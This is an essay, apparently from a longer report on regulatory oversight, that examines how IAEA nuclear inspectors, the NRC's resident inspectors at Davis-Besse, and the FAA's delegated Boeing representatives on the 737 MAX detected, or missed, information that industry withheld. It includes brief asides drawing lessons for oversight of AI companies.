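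At Tarmiya, Iraqi officials said that the plant made transformers. The inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and a great many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation. They took photographs back to Vienna, where a veteran of the American calutron programme sorted them into two piles. He said one pile showed halls for enriching uranium to about 5 per cent and the other showed halls for enriching it further. The inspectors had not identified the plant's purpose when they walked through it, but he had worked on such a plant and recognised the layout from Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

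Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first team left. A second team followed the discs to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days. By the time they got in, the discs were gone. They arrived at the next camp unannounced. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred lorries carrying calutron magnets. On 7 July, Iraq declared its enrichment work.

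Iraq still denied trying to make a weapon. In September 1991, an intelligence tip led a sixth inspection team to two buildings in central Baghdad, where it found a progress report on bomb design among many other papers. Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for days because the inspectors refused to return the documents.

Inspectors found their right to interview anyone harder to use than their right to enter buildings. Iraqi officials sent spokesmen who had learned a prepared account and often did not understand the subject. The inspectors had a centrifuge design that some of the world's best experts could not understand. Iraq took two years to produce the man who could explain it, and he did so in five minutes. Hooper thought that early access to the right people would have cut the inspectors' work on the centrifuge programme from about four years to about four months.

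In 2002 the Security Council allowed inspectors to interview Iraqis abroad. Baute was sceptical, because a scientist who flew out would leave his family behind. He also deliberately never accused interviewees of lying, because they were on duty and under orders.

### Defectors and other people's intelligence

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government expected him to talk and quickly invited the inspectors to Baghdad. Officials blamed Kamel for hiding information and led the inspectors to boxes of documents at his chicken farm. The IAEA found the story unlikely but did not challenge it, fearing that Iraq would stop providing information. From the new material, the inspectors learned that bomb development had gone further than Iraq had said. They also confirmed where the centrifuge project had been,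 which they had not managed to do in more than four years of searching.

When IAEA officials met Kamel in Amman, he added little about the nuclear programme. His departure mattered mostly because of what the Iraqi government thought he might say. This fits Dye's argument that a firm discloses more when outsiders are more likely to learn that it has something to disclose.

Outside information can also be wrong. Inspectors followed intelligence tips to many places that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, including, in February 1992, the supposed site of an underground plutonium reactor. A wasted visit did little harm in Iraq, because the team could go anywhere. Elsewhere, a mistaken request for a special inspection could damage the Agency badly.

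Before the invasion of 2003, some governments claimed that Iraq had been trying to buy uranium from Niger. It took the IAEA months to get the letters behind the claim. Baute examined them and saw within a couple of hours that they were not genuine. The letters had already passed through several governments, and he suspected that analysts had shaped their work to please their superiors. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the Agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Investigators found nothing after the invasion that contradicted this.

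The inspectors could judge the letters because they already had what they called a "coherent picture" of Iraq's programme. They had built it over several years by comparing Iraq's declarations with documents, interviews, suppliers' records and their own measurements. With it, they could tell whether a defector's story was new or repeated something from the 1980s. A regulator without such a picture has to rely much more on the reputation of whoever brings the tip.

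### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 the IAEA examined material that North Korea itself had presented and found strong evidence that the country's declaration was incomplete. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force that April, and the country declared its nuclear material on 4 May. The declaration included a small amount of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and wiped surfaces in the building to collect tiny particles.

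The results did not fit the declaration. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the history of the fuel it had supposedly come from nor the waste. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that did not make a pair. Hooper recalled that the particles indicated three separate operations.

Analysts can estimate when plutonium was chemically separated because one form of it slowly decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, so they can work out the date from the amount that has built up since. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all of it should have given the same date.

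The sampling formula treats a container only as falsified or not, so it cannot account for this kind of evidence. A sample of plutonium also carries traces of how and when it was made, and those traces can contradict a declaration even when every item on the list is present. The North Korean government had chosen what to show but could not control what a laboratory would find. It had also agreed to the wiping voluntarily, when its officials did not know how much the Agency could learn that way. A government that understood the method might have refused, or cleaned the building more carefully.

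The analysis could not show whether the plutonium missing from the declaration amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the Agency wanted to sample two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Inspectors had briefly visited one in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information suggested that it also had a level below ground. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency had used information from a third party.

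On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. His staff showed the Board of Governors satellite images of a waste site that had been hidden under earth and newly planted trees. The Board backed the request. By looking at the images, it also dropped its old objection to using intelligence from member states, which Hooper considered the more important result. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors had reached the right conclusion and taken it to the highest authority available, but they still could not enter the two sites. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the declared facilities, and the IAEA monitored the freeze.

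Inspectors' work was much easier in South Africa, where the government cooperated. South Africa had joined the NPT in 1991 and declared hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. To check whether the declaration was complete, Hooper used 15 years of operating records, which the plant had kept against its own rules, to calculate how much it could have made. He was told the declared figure only after he had given his own. Forensic laboratories dated the ink and paper to check that the records were genuine, and former plant workers explained the gaps. Hooper said that the IAEA would have had no chance without such cooperation. In March 1993 the government admitted that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Perricos believed that the IAEA would otherwise have had to announce the weapons program itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than a research reactor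 needed.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme, managed by Hooper, to build these lessons into ordinary safeguards. Some changes needed no new legal powers. From 1995, for example, the Agency could take environmental samples, such as surface wipes, wherever its inspectors already had access. Before that, it had run trials around nuclear plants in about a dozen countries and offered to let every member of the Board read the full results in Hooper's office, but only the Iranian and Israeli representatives came.

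Other changes needed each state's consent, so the IAEA drew up a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including the use of every building on its nuclear sites, certain kinds of manufacturing, and trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities and take samples there.

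Under the Protocol, Iraq would have had to describe all those buildings at Tuwaitha to the inspectors. It could have lied, but inspectors can check a claim about a particular building by going in and wiping the walls for samples. The Protocol therefore turns part of the problem of checking that a declaration is complete into one of checking that it is correct, which inspectors do much better.

Baute argued that if inspectors had had such powers, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is probably right about Tuwaitha, but Iraq might have worked elsewhere. It ran its centrifuge project from a former water research establishment on the edge of Baghdad, and kept inspectors unsure of the location until 1995, even though they had the right to go anywhere in the country.

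The Protocol gives inspectors much weaker rights than they had in Iraq. Baute worried when newspapers described it as "anytime, anywhere" access, because inspectors must follow a set procedure before they reach a new place. They also have to draw a conclusion about a whole country from a small fraction of the relevant information.

States can also decline to sign an Additional Protocol. In 2023, 181 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and 136 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. For the other 45, the IAEA reports only on whether declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

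## Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse reactor

The operator of an American nuclear power plant cannot plan around inspectors' visits, as Iraqi staff could with the IAEA's twice-yearly visits, because some inspectors have offices at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has kept resident inspectors at commercial plants since 1978, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The NRC's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022). Yet in March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor. NRC investigators concluded that the damage had gone on for at least four years, with resident inspectors at the plant throughout.

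### How the programme works

Most plants have two residents, one senior to the other. They work at the plant full time, can enter any part of it without notice, and read the operator's reports of faults. They are NRC employees, whereas the aviation regulator relies on company engineers for some of its checks. They answer to one of the NRC's four regional offices, which can send specialists to help. The inspection report for Davis-Besse in April and May 2000 (NRC, 2000) lists the plant's two residents, along with a senior resident from another Ohio plant and a reactor engineer. A branch chief in the regional office near Chicago approved the report.

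An inspector who spends years among the same plant staff may come to depend on them for information and share their view of what is normal. The NRC therefore moves residents to other plants after some years and restricts their outside ties to the companies they inspect. These rules protect an inspector's independence, but they can't supply missing technical knowledge.

### Signs of a leak

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse is a steel container that holds the fuel in hot water under high pressure. Its lid, called the head, is 18 feet across and weighs 80 tons. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head to guide the control rods, which operators use to regulate or stop the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode the head's carbon steel. A thin layer of stainless steel protects the inside of the head, but the outside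 can corrode if a nozzle leaks.

When a nozzle leaks, the water usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm. But if some of the water stays liquid, the acid in it becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates. Tests had shown that such a solution could eat away about four inches of steel a year. White powder on a reactor head could be a cleaning problem or the first sign of a serious accident, and an inspector needed to know some chemistry to recognize the danger.

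*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the fullest account of what the inspectors knew and describes several signs of a leak from 1998 onwards. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and Davis-Besse had normally lost 0.06 gallons a minute or less. In mid-1998 the rate rose to as much as 0.8. The operator, FirstEnergy, shut the plant down the next year and repaired a faulty valve, after which the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25. NRC inspectors judged the repair effective, although the plant was still losing water at more than twice its normal rate.

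FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle next to the hole had leaked only about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. This was one-fortieth of the limit and too little for operators to measure directly. Operators estimated unexplained leakage by comparing how much water the system should contain with how much it did contain, then subtracting the leaks they knew about. The estimate varied so much from day to day that it was sometimes negative. A plant with a hole forming in its reactor could easily stay within the limit, so compliance was close to what Milgrom called a neutral signal.

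Other signs were more informative. Before 1998, staff seldom had to clean boric acid off the coolers that chill the air around the reactor, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they did so 28 times, about once a month. Filters on the radiation monitors, which had normally lasted a month, clogged so often that the monitors stopped working hundreds of times. The filters also collected dark particles of iron oxide, which suggested that carbon steel was rusting somewhere. In its 1999 inspection reports, the NRC described these problems as a "distraction to plant personnel".

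Resident inspectors were at the plant for all 28 cleanings, while a visiting team might have seen only one and not recognized its importance. GAO found that the residents knew about every sign of leakage. But FirstEnergy had made the cleaning routine, and the NRC did not consider it important enough for extra inspections.

Rotating inspectors between plants could have helped or hurt at Davis-Besse. An inspector from a plant with clean coolers might have asked why Davis-Besse had to clean its coolers every month. But an inspector who arrived in 1999 would not have remembered when those coolers were clean. Rotation works better if the departing inspector leaves a record of what used to be normal at the plant.

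### The photograph of red rust

In April 2000, Davis-Besse shut down to refuel. A FirstEnergy official told GAO that he had shown one of the resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the reactor head. The inspector did not remember the photographs but had no reason to doubt the official. He said he would not have thought them significant anyway, because he did not know what rust and boric acid might indicate. He assumed the company would deal with the head before restarting the reactor.

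The second resident reviewed all such reports and thought he had quite possibly read this one. He, too, would have relied on FirstEnergy's plan to clean the reactor head. The company did not finish the cleaning, although its work orders and later reports indicated that it had.

Even a suspicious inspector would have struggled to see the whole head. A structure above it left only 18 openings, each five inches by seven, through which staff could look and clean. For more than ten years, FirstEnergy had postponed a modification that would have given a better view, mainly because of the cost. The delay resembles what Ezell and Bucknall call information generation, because it limited what evidence could exist.

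Some staff at NRC headquarters did know that a leaking nozzle could corrode a reactor head. In 1988, after two plants had found serious corrosion on their reactor heads, the agency asked operators to set up programmes to control boric acid. An internal memo of December 1994 concluded that water leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the head. The memo did not treat this as urgent, because some analyses indicated that the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. Meanwhile, the resident inspectors in Ohio knew that there was a leak and that something was rusting.

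NRC staff didn't connect the rust with the leak, partly because inspectors routinely passed on only what they considered important, and they didn't know what the rust meant. From spring 2000, the NRC also restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. The leak was within the limit, so inspectors stopped including it in their reports.

The regional office knew something about the leakage but did not send more inspectors. It considered FirstEnergy a good performer and was busy with plants that had worse records. Its post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant from September 1999 to May 2000, a period that included the refuelling. The regional inspector who oversaw the examination of the head in 2000 told GAO that he did not know of the NRC's letters and bulletins on boric acid, although the agency sent out only about six letters and bulletins a year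 on all subjects.

More staff might not have been enough. Plant operators write several hundred fault reports a month, and residents can follow up only some of them. NRC officials told GAO that even if specialists had heard about the signs, the agency would have acted only if it considered them a significant safety concern. After a separate inquiry into the 2000 refuelling, NRC staff agreed they needed to improve how they identified and responded to such problems (Collins, 2004, in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*). The agency's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, noted that their reply acknowledged an "institutional failure" (Bell, 2004, in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*).

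### FirstEnergy's case for delay

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles. These are more dangerous than cracks along a nozzle's length, because if one goes all the way around, the pressure can shoot the nozzle out of the reactor head. A proper inspection required shutting down the reactor. In August, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait.

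Twelve reactors had already shown cracks or were at high risk. By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one without an agreed inspection date. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. The NRC's Inspector General (2002) set out the company's arguments in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*. FirstEnergy said that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might affect the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio, that the specialised equipment was scarce, and that the people doing the inspection would receive more radiation. It also argued that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 gave reasonable assurance of safety.

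NRC headquarters did not simply accept this. Its staff found the company's photographs from those inspections too poor to justify an exception. They also pointed out that all six other plants with the same manufacturer's reactors had found cracks. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for predicting the next case from a run of similar ones, gives the chance that the seventh would have cracks too:

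(6 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 87.5%

The NRC's rules allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. But some officials believed that they could not shut the plant down for breaking this rule without direct proof of a leak, and they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. They therefore drafted an order on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. The order went to the NRC's commissioners on 21 November.

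### The compromise

On 27 November, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, when its new fuel would be available. Until then it would run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, limit maintenance on safety systems and have an operator ready to start emergency equipment. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. Staff gave more weight to the emergency operator, who they understood would have no other job, but they later learned that he would also have his regular duties.

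About 12 to 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to discuss the offer, and voted twice. When the manager in charge asked whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three voted for the order. He then asked whether they expected a nozzle to fly out, or some other serious event to occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely.

The question in the second vote was much easier for FirstEnergy. The draft order had said the NRC lacked reasonable assurance of safety without an inspection, so the company had to provide that assurance. In the second vote, anyone who still wanted a shutdown in effect had to argue that an accident was likely within a few weeks. The three dissenters told the director of the NRC's reactor office that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order.

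The NRC also calculated the risk. It put the frequency of a nozzle failure that would drain cooling water at 0.02 a year, and the chance that this would lead to core damage at 0.0027. Multiplying the two gives the extra risk of core damage:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500

The NRC estimated the risk over the seven-week delay at about 1 in 200,000. Under its guidance, it would normally have refused a permanent change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Its guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits suggested a maximum of 1 in 2 million, and the seven-week figure was ten times that. NRC officials answered that the delay was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

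FirstEnergy supplied the 0.0027 figure and some of the information behind the 0.02. GAO's consultants objected, more basically, that the calculation covered cracked nozzles but not corrosion of the head. The NRC could have learned from the clogged filters and the rust that the calculation should include corrosion.

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Commission unanimously rejected this. In its reply (Meserve, 2003, in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*), it said that staff had allowed the delay only after agreeing that it posed no significant safety concern, and denied that a shutdown order required absolute proof. GAO could not settle the dispute over motives because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC sent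 FirstEnergy a written explanation a year later.

### The hole in the reactor head

After the shutdown on 16 February, inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go through the wall. NRC staff had predicted more and larger cracks, so their judgement on the question they had asked was sound.

While workers were repairing nozzle 3, it tipped to one side, and they found the hole when they examined the metal around it. The NRC's review, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), dates the discovery to 5 March, although GAO gives 7 March. The hole had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining. The lining was about three-eighths of an inch thick, according to the Inspector General. It was not designed to hold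 pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and its fuel could have melted if the backup systems had also failed.

In a preliminary analysis, the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted two to thirteen months after 16 February. If it had lasted only two months, running until 31 March as originally planned would have left about two weeks to spare. The NRC had sent FirstEnergy to look for the cracks, but the workers discovered the hole by chance, as *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* points out.

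The Commission complained that it was unfair to judge the delay by corrosion nobody knew about at the time. That is a reasonable defence of the people who voted on 28 November, but a weaker one of the NRC as a whole, because its inspectors had known for years about the rust in the filters.

### Penalties and new inspections

FirstEnergy later paid penalties for false statements to the NRC about the condition of the reactor. Federal rules require operators to give the NRC complete and accurate information, and the agency told GAO that it has to rely heavily on this. But the ordinary fines were small. In 2004 the maximum was $120,000 per violation per day, and in the previous financial year the NRC had proposed a total of $120,000 in fines for breaches of the information rule in two other cases. By comparison, FirstEnergy had spent about $23 million on replacement electricity alone during its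 42-day refuelling shutdown in 2000. The hole in the reactor kept Davis-Besse shut for two years, at a cost of about $640 million.

The NRC task force made 51 recommendations. The agency required operators to examine reactor heads more thoroughly and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. It also told inspectors to review all of an operator's fault reports and look for problems that had recurred over five years. GAO estimated that some of the new work would add at least 200 hours of inspection per reactor each year. Many operators also bought new heads made with alloys that resist cracking, according to an NRC fact sheet.

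These changes make another corroded head much less likely, but GAO was less confident about problems nobody had thought of yet. Reviews of earlier incidents at three other plants had also found weaknesses in inspectors' training and in how the NRC shared information. GAO wanted the NRC to look for early signs that a company was putting production ahead of safety. The NRC replied that this would involve it in managing the plants.

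A later leak at the Diablo Canyon plant in California led to a similar argument. Corrosion under insulation, a problem the industry and the NRC already knew about, had caused the leak. The Inspector General examined allegations that the NRC had inspected the pipework inadequately two months before the discovery. In response, NRC staff assessed the findings by whether the inspectors had followed the agency's procedures. However, an inspector can follow a procedure and still miss corrosion if the procedure does not require looking under the insulation.

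### What residents overhear

Resident inspectors are well placed to notice things that a company has not prepared for them. In February 2007, the inspectors at Davis-Besse learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned a new analysis of the hole for a dispute with its insurer. According to the NRC, the consultants concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy had earlier told the NRC that the hole had taken much longer to form.

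If the consultants were right, there was less corrosion for the resident inspectors to miss in 2000 than everyone had supposed. But the company had presumably paid for an argument that would help it recover money, and the NRC's investigators had concluded that the corrosion lasted at least four years. Either way, FirstEnergy was giving its insurer a different account from the one it had given its regulator. The NRC did not know to ask for the analysis until the residents found out about it. A visiting team would have had little chance of hearing about it, but an assessor working inside an AI company might hear of something similar.

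## The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but the manufacturer's employees do much of that work. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a Boeing design meet the rules. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which forced the nose down. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of a test in which a pilot had reacted too slowly to that kind of fault. Congressional investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

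### How delegation works

American law allows the FAA to delegate parts of its certification work to qualified private individuals. At Boeing, these people form a separate unit inside the company. Boeing's engineering teams send the unit their tests and analyses, and a member of the unit, called an authorised representative, decides whether this evidence shows that the design meets a particular rule. Boeing pays the representative, but the decision counts as the FAA's.

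The FAA chooses which decisions to delegate. A small FAA office made the rest and supervised Boeing's unit. After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to review how it had approved the MAX's flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), put Boeing's unit at about 1,500 people and the FAA office at 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, some of them new to the work.

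The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and handed over more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated that too.

The MAX was a revision of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the rules for changed products, Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. It could revise the previous model's documents instead of starting again. What Boeing had to show therefore depended heavily on how it described the changes.

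### The claim about training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. This depended on the safety claim that the two aircraft were similar enough for pilots to learn the differences in other ways.

Boeing had a large financial stake in whether the FAA required simulator training for 737 MAX pilots. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA did. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Its language is harsh, but it draws heavily on Boeing's own emails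 and presentations.

MCAS threatened the claim about training. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by automatically moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight.

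In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. The committee had no evidence that he or she told the FAA.

Boeing's engineers had some reason to think MCAS was not new, because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, because the MAX version differed from the tanker's in important ways. It noted that other aviation authorities have published guidelines on what a manufacturer must bring to their attention, typically based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience. This is a sensible way for 24 engineers to use their time, but it relies on the manufacturer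 to say what is novel. (A regulator that asks AI developers to report only major new capabilities would depend on them in the same way.)

Some FAA staff raised the concern that the many changes to the aircraft might together require more training than Boeing was proposing, even if no single change did. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing changes together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this argument in January 2016.

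### MCAS becomes more powerful

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the MAX also needed help at low speed to meet the FAA's stall requirements, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to move the stabiliser at those speeds. Two senior managers approved the redesign in March 2016. Christopher Hart, who chaired the international review, said the change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one.

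Boeing did not update its safety assessment, which covered an earlier version of the software that worked only at high speed. Boeing reasoned that high speed was still the critical case.

Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Either way, the officials judged whether pilots needed to know about MCAS based on its old design.

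### Ten seconds

Boeing's case for MCAS depended on pilots handling any malfunction. FAA guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic".

This was only one test with one pilot, but it was evidence against Boeing's assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that Boeing's test pilots are not representative of airline pilots. Test pilots presumably have more experience of things going wrong, so an airline crew might well have taken longer.

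Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It later told the House committee that it had no record of giving those documents to the FAA, because it was not required to. At least four authorised representatives knew of the result and did not tell the FAA. If each had independently had a 50% chance of telling the FAA, the chance of all four staying silent would have been one in sixteen. They more likely had a common reason, such as believing that reporting the result was not their job.

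Boeing's staff also raised the problems that later caused the crashes. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot could fight the system and eventually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing had concluded that several wrong activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to normal after each.

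### Who knew what

The FAA divided the work of judging MCAS among several groups, and the international review found that each lacked something important. The Boeing manager who approved the redesign told the House committee about gaps in his own knowledge.

| Who | What they had to judge | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA engineers overseeing Boeing | Whether the design met the rules | Documents that clearly showed MCAS's inputs and limits, or its extension to low speeds |
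| FAA specialists in airline operations | Whether assumptions about pilots were realistic | A full understanding of how MCAS could affect a crew in service |
| FAA training board | What training pilots needed | Full awareness of MCAS, which Boeing had removed from the draft manual |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Whether to approve the redesign | Knowledge that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, and that the test pilot had taken over ten seconds |

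FAA engineers may have learned more from Boeing's briefings than from its documents, but the reviewers could not check this because they did not have access to what Boeing presented. The documents alone would not have helped much, because Boeing had spread the description of MCAS over several of them and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, were in Boeing's internal papers.

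An engineer who thought MCAS operated only in rare high-speed turns could reasonably treat it as minor, and a training specialist relying on that judgement could reasonably leave it out of a course. At Davis-Besse, the NRC could have recognised the danger by combining what its own staff knew. Combining the knowledge of everyone at the FAA who worked on MCAS would still not have revealed the ten-second test.

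The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in its February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash.

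The international reviewers believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, it would probably have pushed Boeing into a safer design. That is plausible, though the reviewers were judging with hindsight, after two crashes. An FAA engineer would have had to ask about the single sensor, and when a Boeing representative asked about it in 2015, the design did not change. But the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, so its engineers had much more influence than a Boeing employee did.

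### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had switched off the stabiliser's power to regain control.

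The next day the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while alarms sounded and the pilots tried to bring it back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

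Boeing's safety case relied on ordinary crews being able to cope with a failed sensor, and both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Some commentators still blamed the airlines. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and the mechanic who replaced the sensor supplied photographs of a different aircraft as evidence of the repair.

### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39 per cent said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. People who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, or more afraid to, so the figure for the whole unit could be higher or lower. The answers also do not show how many representatives changed a decision because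 of pressure. However, the FAA's office at Boeing had separately interviewed representatives and required the company to correct a problem with undue pressure.

Boeing's procedures also made it hard for representatives to talk to the FAA. Representatives who had a question or difficulty first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit. They could contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, to clarify a method of compliance the FAA had already documented, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. Few people would raise a doubt about their employer under those conditions, even though aviation has a confidential reporting system.

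The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the light meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. A representative agreed to Boeing's plan to leave the fault unfixed until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. The committee accepted that not all four instances broke FAA rules or guidance. This makes the arrangement look worse, because a representative could follow the rules and still not tell the FAA something it needed to know.

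A representative who raised a safety concern could not be sure that the FAA would act on it. In a draft 2020 survey of the agency's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them. FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787.

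### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate, and they have good reasons. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft far better than outsiders do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, written largely by people from other countries' regulators, concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved and supervises it properly.

Defenders of delegation can also point to aviation's safety record. Hart wrote in 2019 that airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. Certification deserves some of the credit, but so do pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The record also comes mostly from older designs, so it is weaker evidence about new software that can override a pilot.

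Replacing Boeing's representatives with government staff would be expensive. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, against 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. If these rough figures are about right, replacing Boeing's unit of 1,500 one for one would take almost four times as many people as the FAA has certification engineers for the whole industry. The FAA would also have to find people who understand Boeing's designs, and most of them already work for Boeing.

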